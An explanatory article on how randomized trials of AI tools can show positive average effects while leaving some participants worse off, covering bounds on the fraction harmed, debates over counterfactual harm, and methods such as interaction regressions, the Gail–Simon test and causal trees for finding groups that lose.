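# Who Is Left Worse Off in AI Impact Trials: Uneven Effects and Hidden Harm

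## How can an AI trial with a good average result leave some people worse off?

An AI impact trial is an experiment that measures how an AI tool changes what people achieve, know or believe. Researchers randomly assign people to have the tool or do without it, then compare the two groups on an outcome such as an exam score, a firm's profit or the time a doctor spends writing notes. Because chance decides who gets the tool, any other differences between the groups should be accidental, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to the tool. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call such experiments "human uplift studies" in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, though they consider the term a misnomer because AI does not raise performance in all of them.

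Researchers usually summarize a trial by the tool's average effect on everyone who took part. That average can be positive or close to zero even if the tool made some participants do worse. For example, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* found that an AI business assistant had no detectable average effect on revenues and profits among business owners in Kenya. But the assistant made owners who had been performing poorly do nearly 10% worse, while those who had been performing well may have gained over 15%.

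### Two possible outcomes for each person

Suppose a university tries out an AI study assistant before an exam marked out of 100. One student, Lena, would score 65 with the assistant and 60 without it. Statisticians call these two scores her potential outcomes. The difference between them, +5, is her individual treatment effect. Another student, Tomas, would score 50 with the assistant and 60 without it, perhaps because he lets it do the exercises he needs to practise on. His individual treatment effect is −10.

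Nobody can observe either of these effects. Lena sits the exam once, with the assistant or without it, so we never see the score she would have got the other way. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) describes this as the fundamental problem of causal inference. Letting her sit the exam twice would not solve it, because she would have had practice by the second sitting.

Researchers get round the problem by comparing groups. The average score of the students who happened to get the assistant is a fair estimate of what the whole class would have scored with it, and the average of the others is a fair estimate of what the class would have scored without it. The difference is the average treatment effect. If Y(1) is a person's outcome with the tool and Y(0) the outcome without it, then:

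individual treatment effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

average treatment effect = mean of Y(1) − mean of Y(0), over everyone in the trial

*Evaluation of randomized controlled trials*, a primer for mental health researchers, describes the average effect as the difference between treating everybody and treating nobody. It is also the mean of all the individual effects, including the losses.

### How losses disappear into an average

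Now let the class have 1,000 students, of whom 80% respond like Lena and 20% like Tomas. The average treatment effect is:

0.80 × (+5) + 0.20 × (−10) = 4 − 2 = +2

The university would see an average of about 62 with the assistant and 60 without it, and could reasonably say that the assistant works. But a fifth of the class, 200 students, would score lower with it than without it. The university could not work out that number from the 2-point average gain, because the same average would arise if every student gained 2 points, or if 60% gained 10 points and 40% lost 10. Kallus makes the point about a change with an average effect of zero, which "cannot in earnest be called 'harmless'". The fraction harmed is the share of people whose individual effect is negative, and trial data can usually only narrow it to a range.

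An average also gives every point the same weight. If the pass mark is 55, Lena passes either way, but Tomas passes only without the assistant. In a class of students like these two, the assistant raises the average by 2 points and the failure rate from zero to 20%.

Researchers who suspect such losses can split the participants by a trait measured before the trial, such as earlier grades, and calculate the average effect in each group, called a subgroup effect. The trait is a moderator if the effect varies with it. If the students who lose are exactly the fifth with the lowest earlier grades, the subgroup effects are −10 for them and +5 for the rest. If the same students are spread evenly across all grades, every grade band shows +2, so splitting by grades does not reveal the harm.

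Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose students with low grades make up 40% of the class, and half of them lose 10 points while the other half gain 5. Their average effect is −2.5, everyone else's is +5, and the overall average is still +2. A subgroup effect is itself an average, so some members may have gained and others lost whether it is positive or negative.

### Having access to a tool and using it

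The example has assumed that every student who gets the assistant uses it, but real participants often don't. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and allowed some of them to use AI. All of them then took a test without it. About 70% of the students who were allowed to use AI did so. The average gain of 7.2 percentage points on the test is therefore the effect of having access to AI, because it compares everyone who was allowed to use it, including those who didn't, with those who weren't allowed. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat effect. *Errors in the implementation, analysis, and reporting of randomization*, a guide for nutrition researchers, warns against confusing the effect of being assigned to a diet with the effect of eating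 it.

Comparing users with non-users would not fix this, because people choose whether to use a tool. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 customer-service agents at the e-commerce company Alibaba, about half of whom got an assistant that suggested diagnoses and solutions at the start of a chat. The agents with the lowest customer ratings before the trial used it in 39% of their chats, and those with the highest used it in 18%, so heavy users would have had lower ratings even if the assistant had done nothing.

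Access raised the average customer rating by 0.042 points on a five-point scale and the share of chats in which agents used the assistant by about 0.228. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.184 points, the estimated effect of going from no use to use in every chat. This estimate is valid only if access has no effect on agents who don't use the assistant. Ni and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on agents who never used it, but the 0.184 figure is still less secure than it looks, because their estimate for those agents' ratings was 0.039 points, nearly as large as the overall effect of access.

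When some people who are offered an assistant never use it, the average effect of access understates the harm to those who do, just as it would understate a benefit. If only half of the students like Tomas ever open the assistant, and those who do lose 10 points, the average effect of access for the group is −5 points. A university deciding whether to offer the assistant needs this average, but a student deciding whether to open it needs to know about the 10-point loss.

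### Worse off, left behind, or closer together

People are worse off if their outcome is worse with the tool than without it, and left behind if they gain from the tool but less than others do. Much writing on AI and inequality covers only the gap between groups, which can be the same in both cases. The table shows invented average scores for two groups of equal size.

| | Weaker students | Stronger students | Gap | Average effect | Left behind | Worse off |
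|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50 | 70 | 20 | | | |
| All gain, weaker students more | 60 | 74 | 14 | +7 | Stronger | Neither |
| All gain, stronger students more | 53 | 81 | 28 | +7 | Weaker | Neither |
| Bottom rises, top falls | 62 | 66 | 4 | +4 | Neither | Stronger |
| Bottom falls, top rises | 46 | 78 | 32 | +2 | Neither | Weaker |

When the weaker students' scores rise to 62 and the stronger students' scores fall to 66, the average goes up and most of the gap closes. A headline saying that AI narrows the gap would be accurate, even though the stronger half of the class would on average have done better without AI.

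Ni and colleagues report this pattern at Alibaba. They estimate that access to the AI assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points for the lowest-rated fifth of agents and lowered them by 0.28 for the highest-rated fifth. Some of this apparent levelling may be ordinary drift, because agents with unusually low or high ratings in one month tend to move back toward the middle in the next, with or without AI. The lowest-rated agents with access rose by 0.80, from 2.18 to 2.98, so an effect of 0.81 would mean that the ratings of similar agents without the assistant hardly changed, even though drift would tend to raise them.

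Researchers usually measure the spread of outcomes with the standard deviation (SD), which expresses how far outcomes typically lie from their average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. Researchers also use the SD as a unit to compare effects on different scales, such as exam scores and customer ratings. Contractor and Reyes found an average gain of 7.2 points, or 0.28 SD, which means one SD was about 26 points. The average gain was therefore small compared with the ordinary differences between students.

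If a tool adds exactly 5 points to everyone's score, the spread of scores stays the same, so a difference in spread between trial groups can suggest that the effect varies from person to person. Mills, Higgins and colleagues (2021) use this in *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects Using Analysis and Meta-analysis of Differences* to look for varying effects without knowing in advance which trait matters. In a trial of online therapy for depression, the average symptom score after four months was 14.5 with therapy and 22.0 without it, with standard deviations of 11.2 and 13.5. The narrower spread with therapy is consistent with a treatment that helps the most severely depressed people most, and it isn't a sign that anyone was harmed. It could also arise partly because the scale stops at zero and low scores bunch together there. Differences in how faithfully people follow a treatment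 can change the spread too, so *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* treats a difference in spread as screening evidence only.

An unchanged spread of scores doesn't rule out harm either. If an AI tool raises the scores of half a class from 50 to 70 and lowers the other half's from 70 to 50, the average is 60 and the SD is 10 both with and without the tool, even though half of the students have lost 20 points.

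### Who, on what task, and compared with what

Some of the variation in results comes from differences between people. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had participants teach themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. Access improved performance on average, but the gains followed participants' skill in drawing out, filtering and checking the model's answers rather than their grades or prior knowledge. Participants who lacked that skill gained little or even did worse.

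Whether AI helps can also depend on the task. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) compares two programming trials. Sixteen experienced developers working on their own large projects took 19% longer with AI tools, whereas freelancers writing a small, self-contained web server finished 56% faster. Lobentanzer attributes the difference to task complexity, but the developers differed too, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes. Newer models have also overtaken the tools used in both trials, so the effect sizes may no longer hold. The contrast still matters when interpreting any trial, because the same person may gain on one task and lose on another.

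The effect can also depend on how people use the AI, which is not a moderator because it arises during the trial. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, students who had AI explain the material to them kept an advantage a week later. Those who had AI write for them handed in better essays on the day, but showed no such advantage in their later unaided essays. This second group was only a handful of people, 9% of the AI users, and they may have differed from the others to begin with because they chose to work that way.

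Whether a person is worse off with AI also depends on what the control group had instead. Suppose that Lena scores 60 on her own, 65 with the AI assistant, 64 with a web search and 70 with a human tutor. The effect of the assistant on her is +5 compared with working alone, +1 compared with a web search and −5 compared with a tutor. All three figures are correct, but a school that plans to replace its tutors needs the last one. Paskov and colleagues found that researchers' choices vary widely. Some limit the control group to basic internet search or non-AI tools, and others give it human experts or alternative software.

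Control participants may also use AI against the rules. Proctors kept such use near zero in the trial by Contractor and Reyes. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) inferred that control participants had used AI if they left the page during the task and their text bore direct evidence of AI, or if the text grew by more than 75 words between two snapshots. AI use in the control group makes the two groups more alike, so both benefits and harms are harder to detect.

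### How certain the numbers are

Chance alone will make two groups differ a little, so researchers report how uncertain each estimated effect is. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in 95% of repeated trials. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the tool had no effect on average. A small p-value is evidence of an effect, but a large one does not prove there is none.

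Lobentanzer reviews a trial with 238 physicians that tested two AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. One scribe, Nabla, cut the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5% (confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%, p = 0.02). The other, DAX, cut it by 1.7%, but its interval ran from a 9.4% cut to a 5.9% increase (p = 0.66), so the data are consistent with either a useful saving or a modest loss. Both intervals describe the average effect, so individual doctors may have lost time with either scribe.

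Confidence intervals widen as groups get smaller, which makes it harder to detect harm to a subgroup. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers had a median of 110 participants. If the tool would harm a fifth of the people in a trial that size, that group would have 22 people, perhaps 11 with the tool and 11 without it. If their scores varied as much as those in the test by Contractor and Reyes, the confidence interval would extend more than 20 points on either side of the estimate, and researchers could easily miss a loss of 10 points.

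## Can a trial show how many people were harmed?

A trial can usually show only a range for the number of people a tool harmed, and enrolling more participants does not reduce that range to a single number. But if the lower end is above zero, the tool must have harmed some people, even if its average effect is positive.

### Why more participants don't settle it

Suppose a college randomly gives some students an AI tutor and records who passes the course. Without the tutor, 50% pass, and with it 60% do. Some students would pass either way and some would fail either way. The tutor helps those who would pass only with it, and harms those who would pass only without it. The table shows three classes of 100 students that would all produce these pass rates.

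| Pass either way | Pass only with the tutor (helped) | Pass only without it (harmed) | Fail either way | Pass rate without | Pass rate with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 50% | 60% |
| 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 60% |
| 10 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 50% | 60% |

A larger trial would measure the two pass rates more precisely, but it could not show which of these classes is real. That depends on how many students would pass in both conditions, and each student is in only one. Kallus proves that trial data determine the fraction harmed only in extreme cases, such as when everyone passes with the tutor.

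The data do set limits, though. Let m0 be the pass rate without the tutor and m1 the pass rate with it. Everyone whom the tutor harms would pass without it, so the fraction harmed cannot exceed m0. These students would also fail with the tutor, so the fraction cannot exceed 1 − m1 either. And if the pass rate falls, at least enough students to account for the fall must have lost a pass. This gives:

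lowest possible fraction harmed = max(m0 − m1, 0) = max(0.50 − 0.60, 0) = 0%

highest possible fraction harmed = min(m0, 1 − m1) = min(0.50, 0.40) = 40%

Statisticians call these limits sharp bounds, because every value between them fits the data and no value outside them does.

### How measured traits narrow the range

Now suppose the college knows something about each student from before the trial, such as whether they had studied the subject at school, and that this splits the students into two equal groups, A and B.

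| | Pass rate without | Pass rate with | Lowest fraction harmed | Highest fraction harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half A | 10% | 70% | 0% | 10% |
| Half B | 90% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Everyone, averaging the halves | 50% | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| Everyone, ignoring the halves | 50% | 60% | 0% | 40% |

The overall pass rates have not changed, but the college now knows that the tutor cost between 20% and 30% of its students a pass. In general, if x stands for a person's measured traits, the bounds are:

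lowest = average over everyone of max(m0(x) − m1(x), 0)

highest = average over everyone of min(m0(x), 1 − m1(x))

The lower bound rises because the gains in half A no longer offset the losses in half B. The upper bound falls because at most 10% of half A and 50% of half B could have been harmed, since only 10% of half A would have passed without the tutor and only 50% of half B failed with it. Traits that predict results more accurately narrow the range further, while a trait unrelated to the results does not change it. In a simulation by Kallus, the range shrank from 0–50% to a single value of 25% as the traits became more predictive.

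Kallus also applied the method to a French trial of help for unemployed people, which measured whether they found work within six months. Switching from privately run to publicly run counselling would slightly raise the share who did. The lowest possible fraction harmed was zero when calculated without people's traits, but above zero with them, even after allowing for sampling error. The switch would therefore have left some people unemployed who would otherwise have found work. The method cannot identify those people, because the lower bound counts only the net losses of groups whose average effect is negative.

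When groups are small, the pass rate will fall in some of them by chance. The lower bound counts these falls without subtracting rises in other groups, so it can be too high. Kallus therefore has a computer learn the pattern of effects from one part of the data and uses another part to estimate the bounds. In a large randomized trial, the bounds then remain valid even if the learned pattern contains errors, though they may be wider than necessary.

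Researchers can also narrow the range by making assumptions. If they assume that the tutor harms nobody, the answer is zero, but they have assumed what they wanted to find out. A milder assumption is that students who would do well without the tutor also tend to do well with it. The fraction harmed could then be no higher than 0.50 × 0.40 = 20%, the figure if the two results were unrelated. This assumption fails in the example, even though able students tend to do well in most circumstances. The half that did best without the tutor did worst with it, and the true fraction harmed is at least 20%. A college that had not measured the trait could not have noticed this. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, point out that such assumptions are fundamentally untestable, and that bounds based on them quickly become uninformative when researchers relax the assumptions.

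### Scores and the size of losses

The range is often much wider when the outcome is a score. Suppose 100 students would score from 1 to 100 without the tutor, one at each score, and that their scores with it run from 11 to 110. These scores would arise if everyone gained 10 points, but also if the 11 weakest students gained 99 points each and the other 89 lost one point each. The average gain is 10 points in both cases.

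Nobody would expect a tutor to work like that, but the scores alone do not rule it out. Kallus's bounds for numerical outcomes compare the two groups at every possible score y:

lowest = largest value, over all y, of (share scoring below y with the tool − share scoring y or less without it)

highest = 1 − largest value, over all y, of (share scoring y or less without the tool − share scoring below y with it)

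If 30% of students score below 50 with a tutor and only 10% score 50 or less without it, at least 20% score below 50 with the tutor but would have scored above 50 without it. The reverse comparison gives the upper bound. In the example with 100 students, 50% score 50 or less without the tutor and 39% score below 50 with it. At least 11% therefore score 50 or less without the tutor and at least 50 with it, so they did not lose, and at most 89% did. Measured traits can narrow this range too, but Sawant and Stensrud expect less improvement for numerical outcomes than for yes/no ones.

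A count of losers also treats a loss of one point like a loss of 30. An alternative is the conditional value at risk of individual effects, which is the average effect on the worst-affected share of people. For a yes/no outcome, it depends only on the fraction harmed, h, and the average treatment effect. For the worst-affected share α it equals the largest of three numbers:

−1, −h/α and 1 − (1 − average effect)/α

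The result is −1 if everyone in that share loses a pass, −h/α if the share also includes students whom the tutor does not affect, and the last expression if the share is large enough to include students whom the tutor helps. When the college splits its students into halves A and B, h is between 20% and 30%. The pass rate for the worst-affected half of all students therefore falls by 40 to 60 percentage points, although the overall pass rate rises by 10.

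When outcomes are scores, the measure adds information that a count of losers lacks, but researchers can again only bound it. Kallus shows that subgroup effects give a minimum for the loss among the worst-affected people. In the earlier class, students with low grades, 40% of the total, lost 2.5 points on average while everyone else gained 5. The worst-affected fifth of the class must have lost at least 2.5 points on average, because a group of that size chosen at random from the low-grade students would have lost that much. The worst-affected fifth actually lost 10 points, and the subgroup averages alone don't limit how large that loss could have been.

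### Why a fall at the bottom does not show who lost

Researchers often compare the two groups at the same rank, for example the bottom tenth with AI against the bottom tenth without it. They call the differences quantile treatment effects. The two tenths may consist of different people, so a fall in the bottom tenth does not necessarily mean a loss for the people at the bottom.

In a hypothetical group of ten students, Mira would score 40 without the tutor and the other nine would score 60. With the tutor, one student scores 30 and nine score 60, so the bottom tenth's score falls by 10 points. Mira may have dropped from 40 to 30, or she may have risen to 60 while Jonas, one of the other nine, dropped from 60 to 30. In the second case, the tutor would have helped the weakest student and harmed one who was doing well.

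The fall in the lowest score proves that somebody lost, because it could not have dropped if nobody's score had, but it does not show that the loser was Mira. If the lowest score with the tutor were above 40, Mira must have gained, because everyone would have scored more than 40, but we still wouldn't know by how much. Comparing scores at the same rank with and without a tool measures the effects on individuals only if the tool leaves everyone's rank unchanged. To find out how much weak students gained or lost, researchers have to identify them before the trial, as they did in the study of Kenyan business owners by splitting the owners by earlier performance.

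*Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* (Kim, Su and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes quantile treatment effects from quantiles of individual treatment effects. If all participants were lined up from the largest loss to the largest gain, the median individual effect would be the effect on the person in the middle. In the example with 100 students, the median score rises by 10 points, but the median individual effect could be a loss of one point.

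### Testing how many participants lost

Randomization tests can put confidence limits on these individual effects without assuming anything about how outcomes are distributed, because they rely only on the fact that chance decided who got the tool. Suppose five of ten students get the tutor, and all five score lower than every student without it.

If the tutor harmed none of the five students who received it, they would have scored no higher without it and would still have been the five lowest scorers. There are 252 ways to draw five students from ten, and only one of them picks the five lowest. The probability of drawing that group by chance is 0.4%, so researchers can reject the idea that the tutor harmed nobody.

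If the tutor harmed just one of the five students, nothing limits how well that student would have done without it, so the test allows for the extreme case in which the student would have come top. The draw would then have picked the four lowest scorers and the highest. Whether this is too unusual to be chance depends on how researchers measure it. If they add up the five students' ranks, they get 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 10 = 20, and 19 of the 252 possible draws give a total at least as low. That is 7.5%, above the usual 5% limit, so this test can't rule out that the tutor harmed only one student.

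The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is instead the largest gap between the two groups in the share of students who fall below the same score. Here the gap is 80 percentage points, because four of the five tutored students and none of the others would be at the bottom. Only 10 of the 252 draws (4%) give a gap that large. Researchers can conclude from this measure that the tutor harmed at least two of the five students, but from the rank total only that it harmed at least one.

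Researchers who tried several measures and reported the most impressive result would find harm too often. Kim and colleagues therefore combine several rank measures in one test that accounts for the choice among them. They used it to estimate how many teachers had benefited from a training program in an experiment. The combined test suggested that about half of the trained teachers had benefited, whereas a single, poorly chosen measure could have suggested that only a small minority had. Researchers can use the same method to look for harm by reversing the sign of the outcomes.

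In *Sharp Design-based Inference for Quantiles of Individual Treatment Effects*, Du and Li (2026) use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compute confidence limits. They prove that, under certain conditions, these limits become at least as tight as the sharp bounds as a trial grows. Better statistics can therefore reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but they cannot recover how each person would have done in the other condition. To narrow the bounds further, Du and Li also have to use participants' measured traits.

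### Should individual harm guide decisions?

Statisticians disagree about whether the fraction harmed should matter to decisions. Much of the debate concerns an invented drug trial in which 49% of patients recover with treatment and 21% without it. The average effect is 28 percentage points, but the drug could harm anywhere from 0% to 21% of patients and benefit from 28% to 49%.

Mueller and Pearl argue in *Personalized Decision Making* (2022) that doctors should consider both shares, and that data on what patients choose for themselves can narrow the range of possible values for each. In their example, men and women have the same trial results. Of every 100 men who choose freely, 70 take the drug, of whom 49 recover, and 30 decline it, of whom 21 recover. When the trial gives the drug to all men, 49 of every 100 recover. The men who would choose the drug account for all 49, so none of the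 30 who would decline it recover if they take it. Since 21 of those 30 recover without it, the drug harms 21% of men. The data on women's choices are different, and the same reasoning shows that the drug harms no women, even though the average effect is 28 points for both sexes.

A doctor could use these numbers by giving harm extra weight. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern set out such a rule in *Quantifying Harm*, where they treat the usual rule as a special case of Mueller and Pearl's approach. If λ is the extra weight on harm, the doctor treats a patient if:

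share who benefit > (1 + λ) × share harmed

This is the same as requiring the average effect to exceed λ times the share harmed. With λ = 0, the doctor treats whenever the average effect is positive.

In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) call this approach "dangerously misguided". With λ = 2, the drug would have to benefit more than three times as many men as it harms. It benefits 49% and harms 21%, so a doctor who knows only that a patient is male would withhold it. Only 21 of every 100 men would then recover, instead of 49. Dawid and Senn also doubt that researchers can combine the two kinds of data, because people who join trials often differ from other patients.

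They also object on philosophical grounds that a person may not have a definite outcome under the treatment they did not get. Suppose a student has a 50% chance of passing an exam because she will guess the answer to the deciding question, and an AI tutor makes no difference to her chances. If her luck with the tutor is unrelated to her luck without it, there is a 25% chance that she would pass without it and fail with it. By the definition used so far, a useless tutor would harm a quarter of such students. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, recognize the problem and suggest that decision-makers could use the harm from luck alone as a benchmark when they choose λ.

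Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, trace the dispute to two meanings of harm. Counterfactual harm occurs when a person does worse with a treatment than they would have done without it. Interventionist harm occurs when people with the same known characteristics do worse on average with the treatment than without it. Tomas, the student who loses 10 points with the study assistant, suffers counterfactual harm. If the university knows only that he belongs to a class that gains 2 points on average, giving him the assistant does no interventionist harm, but it does if the university also knows that he has low grades and that students with low grades lose points on average.

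Sarvet and Stensrud say they promote neither approach, but they warn that if the outcome is death, policies that limit counterfactual harm will in general let more people die. Suppose the men in the drug example die if they do not recover. A rule against harming more than 10% of men would prohibit the drug, and 79 of every 100 men would die instead of 51. Nobody could check afterwards whether the rule had spared the people it was meant to protect, because nobody can observe who they are.

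Mueller and Pearl replied that analysts who ignore counterfactual harm would miss the danger to men. In their *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud answer that doctors could ask patients what they want. Among men who want the drug, 70% recover with it and none without it, and these figures are reversed among men who don't want it. Giving the drug only to men who want it would save 70 of every 100, more than treating all or none. Sarvet and Stensrud also prove that, if the two kinds of data are consistent with each other, the lower bound on counterfactual harm is above zero exactly when the average effect is negative among those who want the treatment or among those who don't.

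That result makes Mueller and Pearl's example much less persuasive, because knowing more about the patients solves the problem without giving harm any special weight. It doesn't show what to do when the lower bound is zero and the upper bound is high, so people who put extra weight on harm may still reject a tool that others would accept.

Whether it is reasonable to give extra weight to harm may depend on the decision. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) discusses an objection from Gelman and Mikhaeil. Someone forced to play Russian roulette can choose a gun with a 1 in 6 chance of killing them or one with a 1 in 7 chance. If the player counts a death caused by switching to the safer gun as twice as important as a death prevented by switching, and the two guns' outcomes are unrelated, the rule recommends the more dangerous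 gun, which is absurd. The paper then applies the same numbers to a judge who can release an arrested person or demand cash bail. Bail would prevent a new arrest for 14% of people and cause one for 12%. A judge might reasonably hesitate to cause harm by coercion, even though bail lowers the number of arrests overall.

The 12% in the bail example depends on assuming that each person's outcomes with and without bail are unrelated. The arrest rates alone are consistent with any figure from 0% to 14%. If the judge counts harm double, bail is the better choice as long as it harms fewer than 2.4% of people, so the right decision depends on an assumption that can't be tested.

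### When each step helps most people

In December 2025, Sawant and Stensrud added the objection that comparing treatments by the number of people harmed can rank them in a circle. Their example compares three ways to manage latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the patient ill. Without treatment, one sixth of patients die and the rest keep the latent infection. With strong antibiotics, half are cured but have side effects, and half develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis. With weak antibiotics, one sixth are cured without side effects and the rest develop a less resistant form.

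| Change | Share better off | Share worse off |
|---|---|---|
| From no treatment to strong antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| From strong to weak antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| From no treatment to weak antibiotics | 1/6 to 1/3 | 2/3 to 5/6 |

Each of the first two changes helps at least as many patients as it harms, but after both, most patients are worse off than they would be with no treatment. The same could happen with successive versions of an AI tool if its developer compared each version only with the previous one.

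The circle arises because the count leaves out how much people gain or lose, so avoiding death counts as much as avoiding nausea. Sawant and Stensrud recommend giving each outcome a value and comparing the averages, which always produces a consistent ranking. But the ranking depends heavily on the values chosen. In their own example, one plausible set puts strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, and another reverses the order.

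Koch and colleagues reply that counterfactual reasoning need not produce circular rankings. If decision-makers score each option against all the alternatives at once, each option gets a single number and the ranking is consistent. Circular rankings arise when they compare two options at a time and change the alternative at each step. This answers the charge of incoherence, but decision-makers still need to know how a person's outcomes under different options are related, which a trial cannot show.

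### Deciding with a range

Watson and Beckers point out that a decision may not require the exact fraction harmed. In the trial with recovery rates of 49% and 21%, a doctor who sets λ at 2 should give the drug if it harms fewer than 14% of patients. The trial alone shows only that the drug harms at most 21%, which is not enough to decide. In an example that adds invented data on patients' own choices, the maximum falls to 16%, still above the 14% threshold. If the doctor also assumes that the drug lowers no patient's chance of recovery, the maximum falls to 11.5%, and the doctor should give the drug. This assumption is weaker than assuming that the drug harms nobody, because a patient could still do worse on the drug by chance. However, the data can contradict the assumption but cannot confirm it.

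The same rule can count against a tool with a positive average effect. The AI tutor raises the pass rate by 10 points, so with λ = 2 the college should give it to everyone only if it harms fewer than 5% of students. The overall pass rates are consistent with harm to anywhere from 0% to 40% of students. Splitting the students into halves A and B shows that the tutor harms at least 20% of them, so the college should not give it to everyone. Half B does worse on average with the tutor, so even a college that puts no extra weight on harm would give it only to half A. Then 80% of students would pass, compared with 60% if everyone got the tutor.

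## How do researchers find the groups that lose?

Researchers can pick a trait they suspect matters and compare the effects in the groups it defines, or they can have a computer search many traits for groups with unusual effects. The search can find groups that nobody thought of, but it needs more data and more checking.

Suppose a university randomly gives an AI tutor to 400 of 800 students. As in the earlier class, 40% of students have low grades. Half of those students lose 10 points with the tutor, and everyone else gains 5. Before the trial, the university recorded students' earlier grades, hours of paid work and other traits. The students who lose are those with low grades who also work more than 15 hours a week, but the university doesn't know this. At every grade level, half of the students work that much.

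### Regression with one trait

The simplest method is a regression, which fits an equation to the data. Let T be 1 for students with the tutor and 0 for those without it, and let X be 1 for students with low earlier grades and 0 for everyone else. The university estimates:

score = a + b·T + c·X + d·(T × X) + error

The term T × X is the interaction between the treatment and the trait. With a yes/no trait, the equation simply reproduces four group averages:

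| Earlier grades | Students | Average without tutor | Average with tutor | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 480 | 66 | 71 | +5 |
| Low | 320 | 51 | 48.5 | −2.5 |

The effect is b = +5 for students with higher grades and b + d = 5 − 7.5 = −2.5 for students with low grades. Without the tutor, the gap between the two groups is c = −15.

d is the difference between the tutor's effects on the two groups, not its effect on students with low grades. It would also be −7.5 if the tutor raised scores by 2.5 points for students with low grades and by 10 points for the other group. Students with low grades would then gain less but would not be worse off, so a statistically significant interaction does not by itself show harm. If scores in each group have an SD of 15, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from −11.7 to −3.3, which is strong evidence that the effects differ. But the interval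 for the effect on students with low grades runs from −5.8 to +0.8, so the tutor may make no difference to their scores on average.

X can also be a number, such as the grade itself, and the effect is then a straight line, b + d·X. If the tutor harmed the weakest and the strongest students and helped those in the middle, the line could be flat and the regression would miss both losses.

Researchers can include several traits in one regression. *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning* (Alam, Kundu and Linero, 2025) uses one in which the effect is a constant plus a separate contribution from each trait. In the tutor trial, such a regression with terms for grades and working hours would put the loss for students with both traits at 5.5 points instead of 10, because it cannot represent a loss that occurs only when the two traits are combined. The university could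 add a term for the combination, but ten yes/no traits already make 45 pairs to try.

Researchers who test many groups and report the most striking result can produce false findings, so some register a few groups in advance. *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 189 randomized trials from leading economics journals and found that 76 reported at least one subgroup analysis. The paper argues that looking only at registered groups wastes much of what researchers know about participants.

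### Testing whether the effect changes sign

Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published a test in 1985 for whether a treatment helps some groups and harms others. It starts from the assumption that no two groups have effects in opposite directions, and it works like this:

1. Divide each group's estimated effect by its standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, and square the result.
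2. Add up the squares for the groups with positive estimates, and separately for those with negative estimates.
3. Take the smaller of the two sums. At the usual 5% level, it must exceed 2.71 if there are two groups, 4.23 if there are three and 6.50 if there are five.

The smaller sum is large only when there is good evidence of both a gain and a loss. In the tutor trial, the standard errors are 1.37 points for students with higher grades and 1.68 for those with low grades:

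positive sum = (5 / 1.37)² = 13.3

negative sum = (−2.5 / 1.68)² = 2.2

The smaller sum is below 2.71, so the university cannot conclude that the effect changes sign, even though the interaction is highly significant. The test fails because grouping students by grades alone mixes those who lose with those who gain.

### Letting a tree choose the groups

A causal tree, which Susan Athey and Guido Imbens introduced in 2016, can find the combination of traits without anyone specifying it in advance. The researcher supplies outcomes, treatment assignments and a list of traits, and gets back groups with an estimated effect for each.

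The computer tries dividing the students by every trait at every possible cut-off and estimates the effect on each side. A simple version of the method keeps the split with the largest gain:

gain = share on one side × share on the other × (difference between the two effects)²

If the estimates matched the true effects, splitting by grades would give 0.40 × 0.60 × 7.5² = 13.5. Students who work long hours lose 1 point on average and the others gain 5, so splitting by working hours would give only 0.50 × 0.50 × 6² = 9. The computer therefore splits by grades, then repeats the search within each group. Among students with low grades, those who work long hours lose 10 points and the others gain 5, so splitting by working hours gives 0.50 × 0.50 × 15² ≈ 56. Among the rest, no split reveals a difference. The tree ends with three groups, or leaves, one of which contains the students with low grades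 and long hours. Athey and Imbens's version also penalizes splits that leave the effects too uncertain.

Because the computer chooses one split at a time, it can miss some combinations. Suppose the tutor helped students who had either low grades and short hours or higher grades and long hours, and harmed everyone else. If the gains and losses balanced, splitting students by grades or hours alone would show no difference in the tutor's effect, so the computer might never make the first split. Trees are also unstable, and Alam and colleagues warn that slight changes in the data can produce a completely different tree.

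The computer also tends to choose groups whose effects look extreme partly by chance, because it looks for large differences. Honest splitting corrects for this by using one part of the data to choose the groups and another to estimate their effects. Suppose the university builds the tree with 400 students, and the leaf for low grades and long hours shows a loss of 13 points. Among the other 400 students, about 80 belong to that leaf, 40 with the tutor and 40 without it. If the tutored students average 9 points lower, the university reports a loss of 9 points, with a confidence interval from −15.6 to −2.4. An ordinary confidence interval is valid here because the data from those 80 students weren't used to choose the group.

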